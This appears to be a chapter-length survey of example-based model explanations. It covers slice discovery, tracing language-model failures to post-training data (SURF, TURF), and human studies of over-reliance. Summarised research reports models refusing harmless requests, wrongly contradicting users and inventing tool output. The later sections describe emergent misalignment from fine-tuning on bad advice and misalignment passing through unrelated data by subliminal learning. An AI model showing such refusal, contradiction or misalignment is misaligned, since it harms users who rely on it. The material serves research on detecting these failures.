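Suppose the hospital has chosen 50 example recordings to show what its model does, and wants to know how far staff can rely on them. It sets aside 2,000 new recordings, one per patient, that were not used to train the model or choose the examples. For each recording, a program finds the nearest example and checks whether the model makes the same prediction for both. The figures below are invented.

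| Distance to nearest example | Recordings | Same prediction as the example | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 1,200 | 1,188 | 99% |
| 1 to 2 | 500 | 460 | 92% |
| 2 to 3 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Over 3 | 100 | 55 | 55% |

Overall agreement is 93 percent, but someone who ignored the examples and always guessed "normal" would match the model 88 percent of the time, because it predicts "normal" for 1,768 of these recordings. The distance bands are more informative because they show where the examples stop being useful.

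If the hospital had set a distance limit of 2 before the audit, the examples would cover the 1,648 recordings (82.4 percent) whose nearest example is within the limit and has the same prediction. The other 17.6 percent consists of 300 recordings with no example close enough and 52 whose nearest example suggests the wrong prediction. The hospital should report these two numbers separately, because a reader can see when an example is missing but not when one is misleading.

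The hospital then repeats the calculation for each known subgroup. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about two recordings of the rare form, so the hospital obtains 60 more from other hospitals. It leaves these out of the overall figures because including them would give the rare form far more weight than its true share.

| Group | Recordings | Covered by the examples | Model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
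| Normal | 1,800 | 84% | 97% |
| Common form of the disorder | 198 | 68% | 90% |
| Rare form, extra recordings | 60 | 90% | 5% |

The rare form has the highest coverage and by far the lowest accuracy. The model predicts "normal" for most of these recordings and for their nearest examples, so the examples correctly indicate the model's predictions, but those predictions are wrong. An audit that reported only coverage would make this group look like the safest of the three.

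Sixty recordings are enough to expose such a large fault. But if the model had classified them all correctly, its error rate on the rare form could still be as high as 5 percent, by the same calculation as before. The hospital would need to sample about 60,000 patients at random to find 60 such recordings.

The hospital can add a row only for a form that someone has identified. To look for others, a cardiologist can start with the 352 uncovered recordings and the model's errors, including those the examples cover. Developers can then group the errors by what they have in common. If the hospital adds some of these recordings to the examples, it needs fresh recordings to measure coverage again. It should also repeat the audit when it buys new machines or starts treating different patients, because every percentage in these tables depends on the sample.

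## Explaining failures by their shared pattern and its source in training data

A single failed case and its neighbours rarely explain why a model failed, because the cause is often a pattern that shows only across many cases. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials. It also answered "no" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The last two questions mean nearly the same thing, so someone who saw only one of them would be unlikely to guess what triggers the error.

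The heart model has the same problem. It made about 75 errors on the 2,000 recordings in the hospital's audit. Suppose 30 of those errors were on recordings from one brand of machine. A cardiologist who looked at one of these recordings would have no reason to suspect the machine, because the recording also came from a patient of a certain age, on a certain day and in a certain ward. Comparing error rates could give a reason. If that brand made 200 of the 2,000 recordings, the model is wrong on 15 percent of them and on only 2.5 percent of the rest. If it made 800, the error rate is about 3.75 percent in both groups, so the brand doesn't help explain the errors.

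### Grouping errors into slices

The comparison is easy once someone thinks to consider the machine. Slice discovery is for cases where nobody has thought of the relevant attribute. It searches for slices, which are groups of examples that share an attribute, on which the model does badly.

Some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. These models often missed patients without a drain, many of whom still needed treatment. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, call this a correlation slice, because the model learned a cue that usually accompanies the disease. They also describe rare slices, which have few training examples, and noisy-label slices, where the training labels are often wrong. The remedy depends on the kind of slice, since more training examples could fix a rare slice but would do little for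 one whose labels are wrong.

Their method, Domino, has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model trained on pairs of images and captions, such as CLIP, converts each test image into an embedding. The same model can embed text, so images and phrases are directly comparable.
2. **Slice.** A clustering program groups images that have similar embeddings, the same label and the same prediction.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the embeddings in each slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.

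The second step fits a mixture model, which treats each example as a draw from one of several overlapping clusters. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ its label, $\hat{y}_i$ the audited model's prediction and $S_j$ the $j$-th slice. The program looks for the slices that maximise

$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with embeddings. Suppose two slices of equal size contain only recordings of the disorder, and the model predicts "disorder" for 90 percent of slice A and "normal" for 90 percent of slice B. One recording that the model wrongly calls normal has an embedding three times as likely under A as under B. If $\gamma$ is 0, the odds are three to one that the recording belongs to A. If $\gamma$ is 1, A's score is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and B's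 is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the odds are three to one that it belongs to B. A higher $\gamma$ groups the errors together, even if their embeddings are more like those of cases that the model got right.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the slice in 36 percent of settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photograph settings with a rare slice, its first phrase named the slice correctly 35 percent of the time, and its top ten phrases included the correct name 57 percent of the time.

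The choice of embedding made a large difference. In tests of trained models on photographs, precision (the share of a slice's top ten images that belonged to the weak group) was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the audited classifier's own embeddings than with CLIP's. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. A model that never learned to detect a rare form may not represent it, so clustering in the heart model's own embedding would leave the ten recordings with the notch scattered, while another model's embedding might keep them together.

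Domino still missed almost two-thirds of the known slices, and its developers warn that such tools can give a false sense of security. Domino also needs enough examples to form a cluster. The rare slices in the tests made up 1 to 10 percent of a class. The about two recordings of the rare form in the hospital's audit sample would be too few to form a cluster.

### What people conclude from a slice

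A slice is a set of examples, and someone still has to work out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs, then ran Domino and another method, PlaneSpot, on five kinds of object, including giraffes and broccoli. They used random sets of the network's errors as a baseline.

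Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 photographs. For each set, they described a group on which the network seemed to do badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then tested these hypotheses by collecting new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

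| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct hypotheses | Photographs that fitted the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

For correctness, only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Domino's score may have been slightly helped by the way Johnson and colleagues chose photographs, because they used CLIP to find candidates before checking them by hand, and Domino is built on the same kind of embedding.

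Participants' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of the photographs in a slice fitted their description. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs did, 60 percent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 percent of all hypotheses based on the two methods. Participants also often described the same slice differently. The three people who saw each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices, and gave three different descriptions for 30 percent.

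Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods cause the problem because they select for errors. Suppose a network detects 70 of 100 trains in snow and 70 percent of trains overall. The 30 snowy failures look alike, so a method that gathers errors may put them in one slice. Anyone who sees that slice will conclude that the network does worse in snow, which is false. The slice leaves out the 70 snowy trains that the network detected, which would correct the mistake. Johnson and colleagues therefore propose tools that search for counter-evidence, meaning cases that match the suspected failure pattern but that the model handles well.

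### Cues that nobody suspects

Slice discovery starts from errors, but a list of influential training examples can be made for any prediction, so it might reveal that a model relies on a bad cue before the cue causes an error. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with cues they had planted.

In one test, a network estimated children's stage of development from X-rays of the hand. The researchers added a hospital's tag to the training X-rays of children in the pre-puberty group, and the network learned to use it. They confirmed this by adding the tag to other X-rays, which usually changed the prediction to "pre-puberty". They then compared influence rankings from this network with those from one that ignored the tag.

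When the query had a tag, the faulty network's top training examples included more tagged X-rays, but when it had none, a statistical test found no difference between the two networks' rankings. To find the fault, a developer would have to pick a tagged X-ray and notice that the top training images were tagged too, which is unlikely unless the developer already suspects the tag. The test was fairly coarse because it compared only how many of the top examples shared the query's class. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations and argues that some types of explanation may reveal unknown cues.

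Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible false cues.

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
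| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| With influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the training examples made people more cautious about both models but did not help them tell which one was faulty. The warning did not help either. This is strong evidence against relying on lists of training examples to find an unknown cue, but it is little evidence about whether they can help confirm a suspected one.

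Slice discovery could give a reason to suspect the cue, but only if the cue causes errors in the test set. If every tagged X-ray in the test set also comes from a child in the pre-puberty group, the faulty network classifies them all correctly, so there is no slice of errors to find.

### Searching for failures with new inputs

A developer can also create inputs that the test set lacks, which is easiest with generative models because they take a written prompt. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on prompts that combined 758 things with 437 attributes. It started with single things such as "dog" and added attributes one at a time, skipping "jumping dog" if "dog" had already failed. Each prompt produced 25 images, and the prompt counted as a failure if fewer than 80 percent of a second model's descriptions of those images matched it.

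The search found more than 247,000 failing combinations in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older image generator. That number depends heavily on the 80 percent threshold, since 84 percent of the combinations with one attribute failed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also compared the failures with the training data, and attributed a failure to scarcity when its combination was much rarer there than others with the same number of attributes. They caution that more data may not fully fix these failures, and they did not retrain the generator to test this.

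Murray and colleagues apply a similar search to language models, then trace the failures they find to the post-training data. Post-training turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. Developers assemble the data for this stage from many separate datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. A chunk may also contain accidental patterns. If the prompts in a coding dataset use unusually formal language, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. Murray and colleagues call this chunky post-training.

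Their search program, SURF, needs only a description of the failure to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right. It works with a large pool of prompt attributes, for example "the query is in Russian", and goes through the following steps:

1. Draw up to five attributes from the pool and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Repeat this until there are about 360 prompts.
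2. Send the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have another language model score each response from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. Scores above 70 mean an unambiguous failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
5. Give each attribute $a$ a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and draw from the pool in proportion to these weights in the next round:

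$$w(a)=\sum_{j\,:\,a\in A_j}s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. Suppose the search has kept three prompts: a formal one that scored 90, a formal one about science that scored 80, and one about science in Russian that scored 30. The weights are 170 for formal wording, 110 for science and 30 for Russian, so each new draw has about a 55 percent chance of being formal wording. A single search tends to settle on one kind of prompt, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 searches in parallel.

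They applied SURF to several leading models of the time and to Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The table shows how many of the 75 prompts from each search produced the failure.

| Model | Wrongly contradicts the user | Refuses a harmless request | Gives unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 100% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9% | 1% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 100% | 0% |
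| Gemini 3 | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Tülu 3 | 85% | 97% | 47% |

These results come from a search for the worst cases, so unlike the estimates from RareTrap, they don't measure how often a failure occurs. When Murray and colleagues rephrased the top prompts 20 times each and sampled 100 responses to every version, the average failure rate was usually still in the tens of percent, so the failures did not depend on one exact wording. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models, which describe how the models should behave, lowered the rates considerably.

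### Tracing a failure to a pattern in the data

For most of these models, outsiders cannot look for the cause because the training data are secret. Ai2 has published Tülu 3's, so Murray and colleagues built a second program, TURF, to trace its failures to patterns in about 940,000 post-training examples. In advance, a language model describes every training prompt with ten short attributes and every training response with ten more. TURF embeds all of these and sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together. Given a faulty response, it then does the following:

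1. One language model lists ten attributes of the response without knowing what is wrong with it. A second, which does know, picks the three most responsible for the failure. Each of these is a crux.
2. For each crux, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts behind those responses and counts how many hits each cluster of prompt attributes gets.
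4. It finds the cluster for each attribute of the prompt that caused the failure. The attribute whose cluster has the most hits is the suspected trigger.

TURF differs from showing nearest neighbours because it separates prompts from responses. The neighbours of a failed prompt may resemble it in topic, tone, length or layout, with no indication of which matters. TURF starts from what the model did wrong and searches for what is common to the prompts from which it learned such responses. Murray and colleagues first tried embedding whole prompts, but the embeddings mixed meaning with style, and short attributes worked much better.

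In one failure, Tülu 3 wrote code in answer to formally worded questions that had nothing to do with programming. The crux was "the response provides extensive code examples", and formal, elaborate vocabulary got 831 of the 1,000 hits. TURF does not correct for how common an attribute is, so if 80 percent of all training prompts were formal, 831 hits would mean almost nothing. A separate word count supplies some of the missing comparison. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

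Another trace is more convincing, despite a much lower count. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models. The trigger TURF identified was a question about who created an AI model, with 212 hits. Only 220 of the 940,000 training prompts teach Tülu 3 about its own identity, so a random draw of 1,000 examples would contain about 0.2 of them. The model evidently learned from these prompts to answer "Ai2" when asked who made a model, and nothing in them showed when that answer would be wrong. A developer who looked at any one of them would see a reasonable question with a correct answer.

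### Testing the suspected cause

A count can only show that a pattern in the data matches the failure, so researchers have to change the data and retrain the model to test whether the pattern causes it. Murray and colleagues did this for Tülu 3's tendency to deny true facts. If someone asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model may reply that he did not invent it.

The suspected source was a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a user is wrong. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the correct response is to reject the premise. These responses are all true, but almost every question in this form has a false premise, so the model can get them right by denying whatever the question assumes.

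Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model with different numbers of these questions and of questions in the same form about real inventions. Removing false-premise questions or adding true ones made the model less likely to deny true facts. Every version still rejected more than 90 percent of the false premises, so these changes preserved the behaviour the data were meant to teach. When they also left out the rest of the 11,000 prompts, the model contradicted users less often in general, which suggests that the 250 questions were only part of the cause.

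They also retrained the model to test the source of a harmless habit. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples have this pattern, and versions trained without the phrase never used it.

Changing the prompt takes less computation than retraining and can also provide good evidence of a failure's source. One of Tülu 3's maths datasets often uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65 percent of its answers call a piece of mathematical software that Tülu 3 cannot run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 called the software 50 percent more often, made up its output, and got more answers wrong. They also gave 1,500 logic questions the layout of one of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average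 and its score fell by 14 percent. Qwen2, a model with different training data, was hardly affected, so it is unlikely that the new layout simply made the questions harder.

Murray and colleagues did not test the formal-wording and identity traces by retraining, so these remain well-supported suspicions. TURF also searches only the examples of good responses that Tülu 3 learned from in the first stage of post-training. A later stage, which rewards the model for preferred or correct answers, strengthened some of the habits and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict. They studied only single responses, not longer conversations. Because the method counts attributes that a language model has put into words, it can find only patterns that can be described.

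### Influential examples without a common description

Some failures have influential training examples but no pattern that anyone has named. The main case is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad career advice, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, investigated which examples cause this. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions on other matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model judged more than 95 percent of the answers acceptable before fine-tuning and about 45 percent misaligned afterwards. They then estimated each example's influence on the misaligned answers with a version of the influence formula, removed different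 selections of examples, and trained 12 new models for each selection.

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | 45% |
| Without a random 20% | About 45% |
| Without the most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Without the least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

The scores track how much training data contributes to misalignment. In another test, Paulo and colleagues trained models on a tenth of the data at a time. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. A tool that rates text for harmfulness was less useful, since removing the advice it rated most harmful made no significant difference.

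But the scores do not explain the failure. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate how wrong, harmful, subtle and confident the advice in each example was, and how vulnerable the person asking seemed. Influential examples tended to be more wrong and more overconfident, but the link was moderate, and selecting data by these ratings changed the results less than selecting it by influence. Paulo and colleagues say they have no convincing hypothesis about what the influential examples have in common.

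The rankings also depend on the model. Two training runs of the same model produced rankings that correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Nobody could therefore determine how influential an example is from its text alone.

No small group of examples is responsible for the misaligned answers. Without the most influential fifth of the data, about 1,180 examples, the model still gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. A page with the top five examples would be especially misleading here, because a reader who saw five alarming ones would probably conclude that a few examples caused the failure.

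Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned models on harmful responses from one of 12 combinations of a topic (medicine, finance or sports) and a task (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing or summarising), then tested them on all 12. The misbehaviour spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write harmful summaries of medical texts. Someone who searched the training data only for financial examples would therefore miss the source of the bad financial advice.

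### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, reading the training examples does not help explain what the model learned. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the version of this work published in *Nature*, reports that broad misalignment can pass to a student in the same way.

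An attribution method could in principle find the responsible examples, because it does not depend on what they mean. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three gradient-based methods on three models and found that they identified the responsible data in some settings but not reliably. Even a perfect method would give the reader only lists of numbers such as "753, 918, 426", which would not explain the model's preference for owls.

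Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, suggest why single examples reveal so little. They score each response $r$ to a prompt $p$ by how much more likely it is when the model has an instruction to show the trait than when its instructions are neutral:

$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid \text{trait},p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(r\mid \text{neutral}_k,p)$$

Number sequences from a teacher with the trait have a positive average score, but many individual sequences score below zero. For single examples, the score barely predicted how far one training step moved the student towards the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and its student's total movement was between 0.77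 and 0.85.

Simple arithmetic shows how a weak signal can build up. Suppose each example pushes the student towards the trait by $\mu$ on average, with random variation of size $\sigma$. After $n$ independent examples, the total push is $n\mu$ but the random part has grown only to $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{n\mu}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}=\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

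If $\mu$ is a twentieth of $\sigma$, the push from one example is too small to detect in the noise, but after 10,000 examples the combined push is five times the combined noise. Group averages nearly always correlate more strongly than single values, and each of Liu and colleagues' group correlations rests on only ten students, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the explanation fits the failure of example lists well, since the cause is a slight tilt across thousands of sequences that isn't visible in any one of them.

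It is less clear how widely subliminal learning occurs. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues consider the mechanism unknown and say they tested simplistic traits, such as favourite animals. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer when the teacher and student were different models. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. Liu and colleagues used LoRA, so their results may not carry over to training that updates all of a model's parameters.

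Askin and colleagues separated the effect of the teacher model from the effect of the data. With the same teacher, changing the data changed how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher determined which tasks and topics the misalignment affected most. For a failure of this kind, a record of which model generated the training data may therefore explain more than any single example in that data.

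An example's effect can also depend on the rest of the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed that the same examples mattered little in one training set and a great deal in another. A developer who suspects certain examples should therefore test them by removing them from the full training set, because training a model on them alone could make them look harmless.

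## Testing whether examples help people predict the model and catch its errors

Coverage measures how well a set of examples indicates a model's predictions, but readers still have to draw the right conclusions from the examples. Experiments with people measure four outcomes: whether people like an explanation, can predict what the model will do, make better decisions with the model's help, and reject its wrong outputs. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

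The last two are easy to confuse. Let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $\alpha$ the share of its wrong outputs that people accept, and $\beta$ the share of its correct outputs that they reject. A high $\alpha$ is called over-reliance and a high $\beta$ under-reliance. If there are only two classes, rejecting one means choosing the other, so people's own accuracy is

$$p\,(1-\beta)+(1-p)(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and people reject 20 percent of its correct outputs ($\beta$) and accept 40 percent of its wrong ones ($\alpha$). Their accuracy is 78 percent. If an explanation made the model more persuasive, and so lowered $\beta$ to 10 percent and raised $\alpha$ to 60 percent, their accuracy would rise to 85 percent even though they would catch fewer errors. On the rare form of the heart disorder, which the model gets right only 5 percent of the time, the same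 change would lower doctors' accuracy from 61 to 42.5 percent.

### What people like and ask for

In the online game QuickDraw, a neural network tries to guess what people are sketching. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 1,150 users. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, the game showed either training drawings of the intended object or drawings from similar classes. Users who saw drawings of the intended object felt that they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Drawings from similar classes did not always improve users' opinions of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations.

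These results concern only people's perceptions. The players knew what they had meant to draw, so they did not need help to notice an error. It is also unclear whether people should think a system is more capable just after it has failed, and the less popular examples may have given a more accurate impression of the system.

*EUCA* interviewed 32 people with no technical training in AI about what they wanted from explanations. Participants imagined selling a house, checking their risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car or preparing for an exam on birds, then picked and ranked cards that showed different forms of explanation. According to the resulting guidelines, similar examples are easy to understand and useful for checking a decision, but they do not point out which features to compare. Counterfactual examples could confuse people.

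Users may also not see the point of typical examples, so the guidelines suggest showing variations within a class or edge cases instead. In the car scenario, the buyer wants to know whether the autopilot copes with different roads, weather and light. A typical daytime scene would not answer that question, but an unlit road at night might. The cards were mock-ups with placeholder content, so the interviews are evidence of what people want to see, not of what would help them.

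### Predicting what the model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, directly tested whether people could predict a model's outputs. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One classifier predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of the test inputs were ones the model got wrong, so participants could not do well just by working out the correct answer.

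In a forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same examples again with explanations and repeated the predictions. In a counterfactual test, participants saw an input with its label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They answered again after seeing an explanation of the original prediction.

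One of the five explanation methods used a network that classifies each input by its closest learned prototype. Participants saw that prototype with the class score and any important features. These explanations raised participants' accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of 63 percent. On the forward test, accuracy fell by 2.6 points from about 70 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

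One counterfactual item started from the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model had classified as positive. The prototype was another review that moved from complaint to mild praise, and the edited version kept that pattern. The correct answer was that the prediction would stay the same. Three of six answers were correct before the explanations, and five of six were correct with explanations from the prototype method or a feature-importance method.

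The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Hase and Bansal report 20 comparisons, two of which were significant, when about one would be expected to be significant by chance. Participants also answered the same questions twice, and no group repeated them without seeing explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain. If the effect is real, it is probably because a prototype helps when the reader can compare it directly with a particular input. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some found that difficult.

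The forward test is closer to what coverage is meant to achieve, but the evidence from it is poor. In Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment, too, no explanation helped people guess the model's predictions for new houses. The four-person pilot of MMD-critic had better results, but it tested whether people understood the data, not the model.

Ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. Participants rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, a range consistent with no relationship.

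### Decisions when the model is right and when it is wrong

*How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports some of the most favourable results. Thirty-three employees of a US national laboratory decided whether to follow a classifier's suggestions about which of ten species a leaf came from. Sometimes they saw only the leaf and the suggestion, and sometimes they also saw leaves from the classifier's training data, grouped by species or linked by similarity. In each condition, 20 suggestions were right and seven were wrong.

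The method for choosing those leaves combined similar cases with contrast cases. It linked each leaf to its nearest neighbours and followed the shortest paths outward from the query. It ended each path at the first leaf of another species and discarded paths that never reached one. The display therefore showed which species the query might be confused with.

Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with every version of the explanation, in one comparison by about one standard deviation. With photographs of the leaves, they also rejected fewer correct suggestions and made almost no bad decisions. Charts of the 14 measurements the classifier used were much less effective, and it was unclear whether they affected how often participants rejected correct suggestions.

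The charts were closer to what the classifier computed, but the photographs led to better decisions. A page of labelled leaves works like a field guide, so a participant can identify the leaf without understanding the classifier. This helps someone who has to name a leaf, but it is not evidence that the examples explained the model. Participants also learned after each decision whether the suggestion had been right, and doctors rarely get that feedback.

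In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), the examples also gave information about the model's mistakes, because each came with its true label and the model's prediction for it. Twenty-six participants either judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 or guessed someone's profession from an online biography. They first answered 16 questions alone. They then answered the same questions with the model's prediction, along with feature-importance scores for eight questions and the two nearest training cases for the other eight.

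The table adds up the results for both tasks and gives the share of correct decisions.

| Condition | Model right (130 decisions) | Model wrong (78 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, questions later shown with features | 73% | 40% |
| With the model and features | 88% | 21% |
| Alone, questions later shown with examples | 68% | 49% |
| With the model and examples | 88% | 44% |

The two explanations worked equally well when the model was right. When it was wrong, feature explanations halved the share of correct decisions, while examples barely changed it, so examples did not help participants catch more errors than they would have without the model. Overall, participants with examples were right about 71 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent when they worked alone and 62.5 percent for the model on the same questions. No group saw the prediction without an explanation, so the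 over-reliance in the second row could come from seeing the prediction itself.

Eleven participants preferred features and ten preferred examples, but seven of the eleven who preferred features made better decisions with examples.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to the hospital's problem. Eleven physicians and three medical students examined single heartbeats that a neural network had classified as normal or as one of three kinds of abnormal beat. One interface overlaid the nearest training beats and showed how many of the nearest 50 had each label. Another highlighted the parts of the beat that mattered most to the prediction and gave the network's probability.

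| Prediction | Agreed, with highlighted features | Agreed, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% |

With neighbours, participants accepted far fewer wrong predictions and slightly more correct ones. The first difference is about 14 of 56 decisions in each condition, so its size is uncertain. Again, every group saw an explanation, and the highlights may have done some harm. Seven participants who were inclined towards the correct class persuaded themselves to accept a wrong prediction when they used the highlights. One started to call a beat abnormal, saw that the network had predicted "normal", and found features to support that prediction.

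Participants could use the neighbours to question a prediction. One physician examined a heartbeat whose neighbours were mostly normal and noticed that the beat and its abnormal neighbours lacked a wave that the normal ones had. The physician correctly concluded that the beat was abnormal, despite the majority. This required medical knowledge and an interface that showed neighbours whose labels differed from the prediction.

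### Neighbours that make an error look right

Other experiments found that examples can make errors less obvious. Kenny and colleagues asked people to judge whether a neural network had classified handwritten digits correctly, and showed some of them nearest neighbours from a twin system. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) reports that people who saw the neighbours judged misclassifications to be more correct than the other participants did, although they still recognised them as errors. The neighbours had no such effect on judgements of correct classifications.

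Ford and Keane repeated the task with 96 English speakers, using familiar digits and the numerals of Kannada, an Indian language with its own script. Before each part, participants saw a standard image of every numeral. Each classification then came with three neighbours. Excluding neutral ratings, participants recognised almost all correct classifications for familiar digits and 90 percent for Kannada numerals. They recognised 77 percent of the errors on familiar digits but only 43 percent on Kannada numerals.

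Participants still rated the neighbours for misclassified Kannada numerals 3.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, slightly higher than those for misclassified familiar digits. The experiment shows that errors are hard to spot in an unfamiliar subject, but it can't show whether the neighbours made them harder to spot, because every participant saw neighbours. Kenny and colleagues' comparison is better evidence of that effect.

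### Why the results conflict

Lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues' participants were not botanists, but they caught nearly all the errors when they had photographs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the five participants who did worst without help improved from 44 to 53 percent with examples, though this result is based on only 40 decisions.

The information the examples could reveal seems to matter more. Twin-system neighbours usually share the query's predicted class, so they tend to support the prediction even when it is wrong. By contrast, Yang and colleagues always included rival species, Suresh and colleagues showed neighbours with other labels, and Chen and colleagues showed the model's mistakes on similar cases.

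The model's mistakes on neighbouring examples had a large effect on people's decisions. When the model was wrong on the query and on both neighbours, Chen and colleagues' participants made the right decision 20 times out of 23. When it was wrong on the query but right on both neighbours, they did so only 9 times out of 33. Chen and colleagues use this difference to explain why an earlier study by Wang and Yin, which showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, found no advantage for examples.

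Such a warning depends on the model making mistakes on the stored cases. A model that fits its training set almost perfectly will make hardly any mistakes there, even if it often fails on new inputs. In that case, the neighbours should include labelled cases that the model did not train on.

People find it hardest to catch a model's mistakes when they would have made them too. In Chen and colleagues' study, when the model was wrong but participants had been right on their own, they made the correct decision with examples in 24 of 38 cases. When they had also been wrong, they did so in only 10 of 40. With features, participants did worse in both situations, deciding correctly in 13 of 31 cases and 3 of 47.

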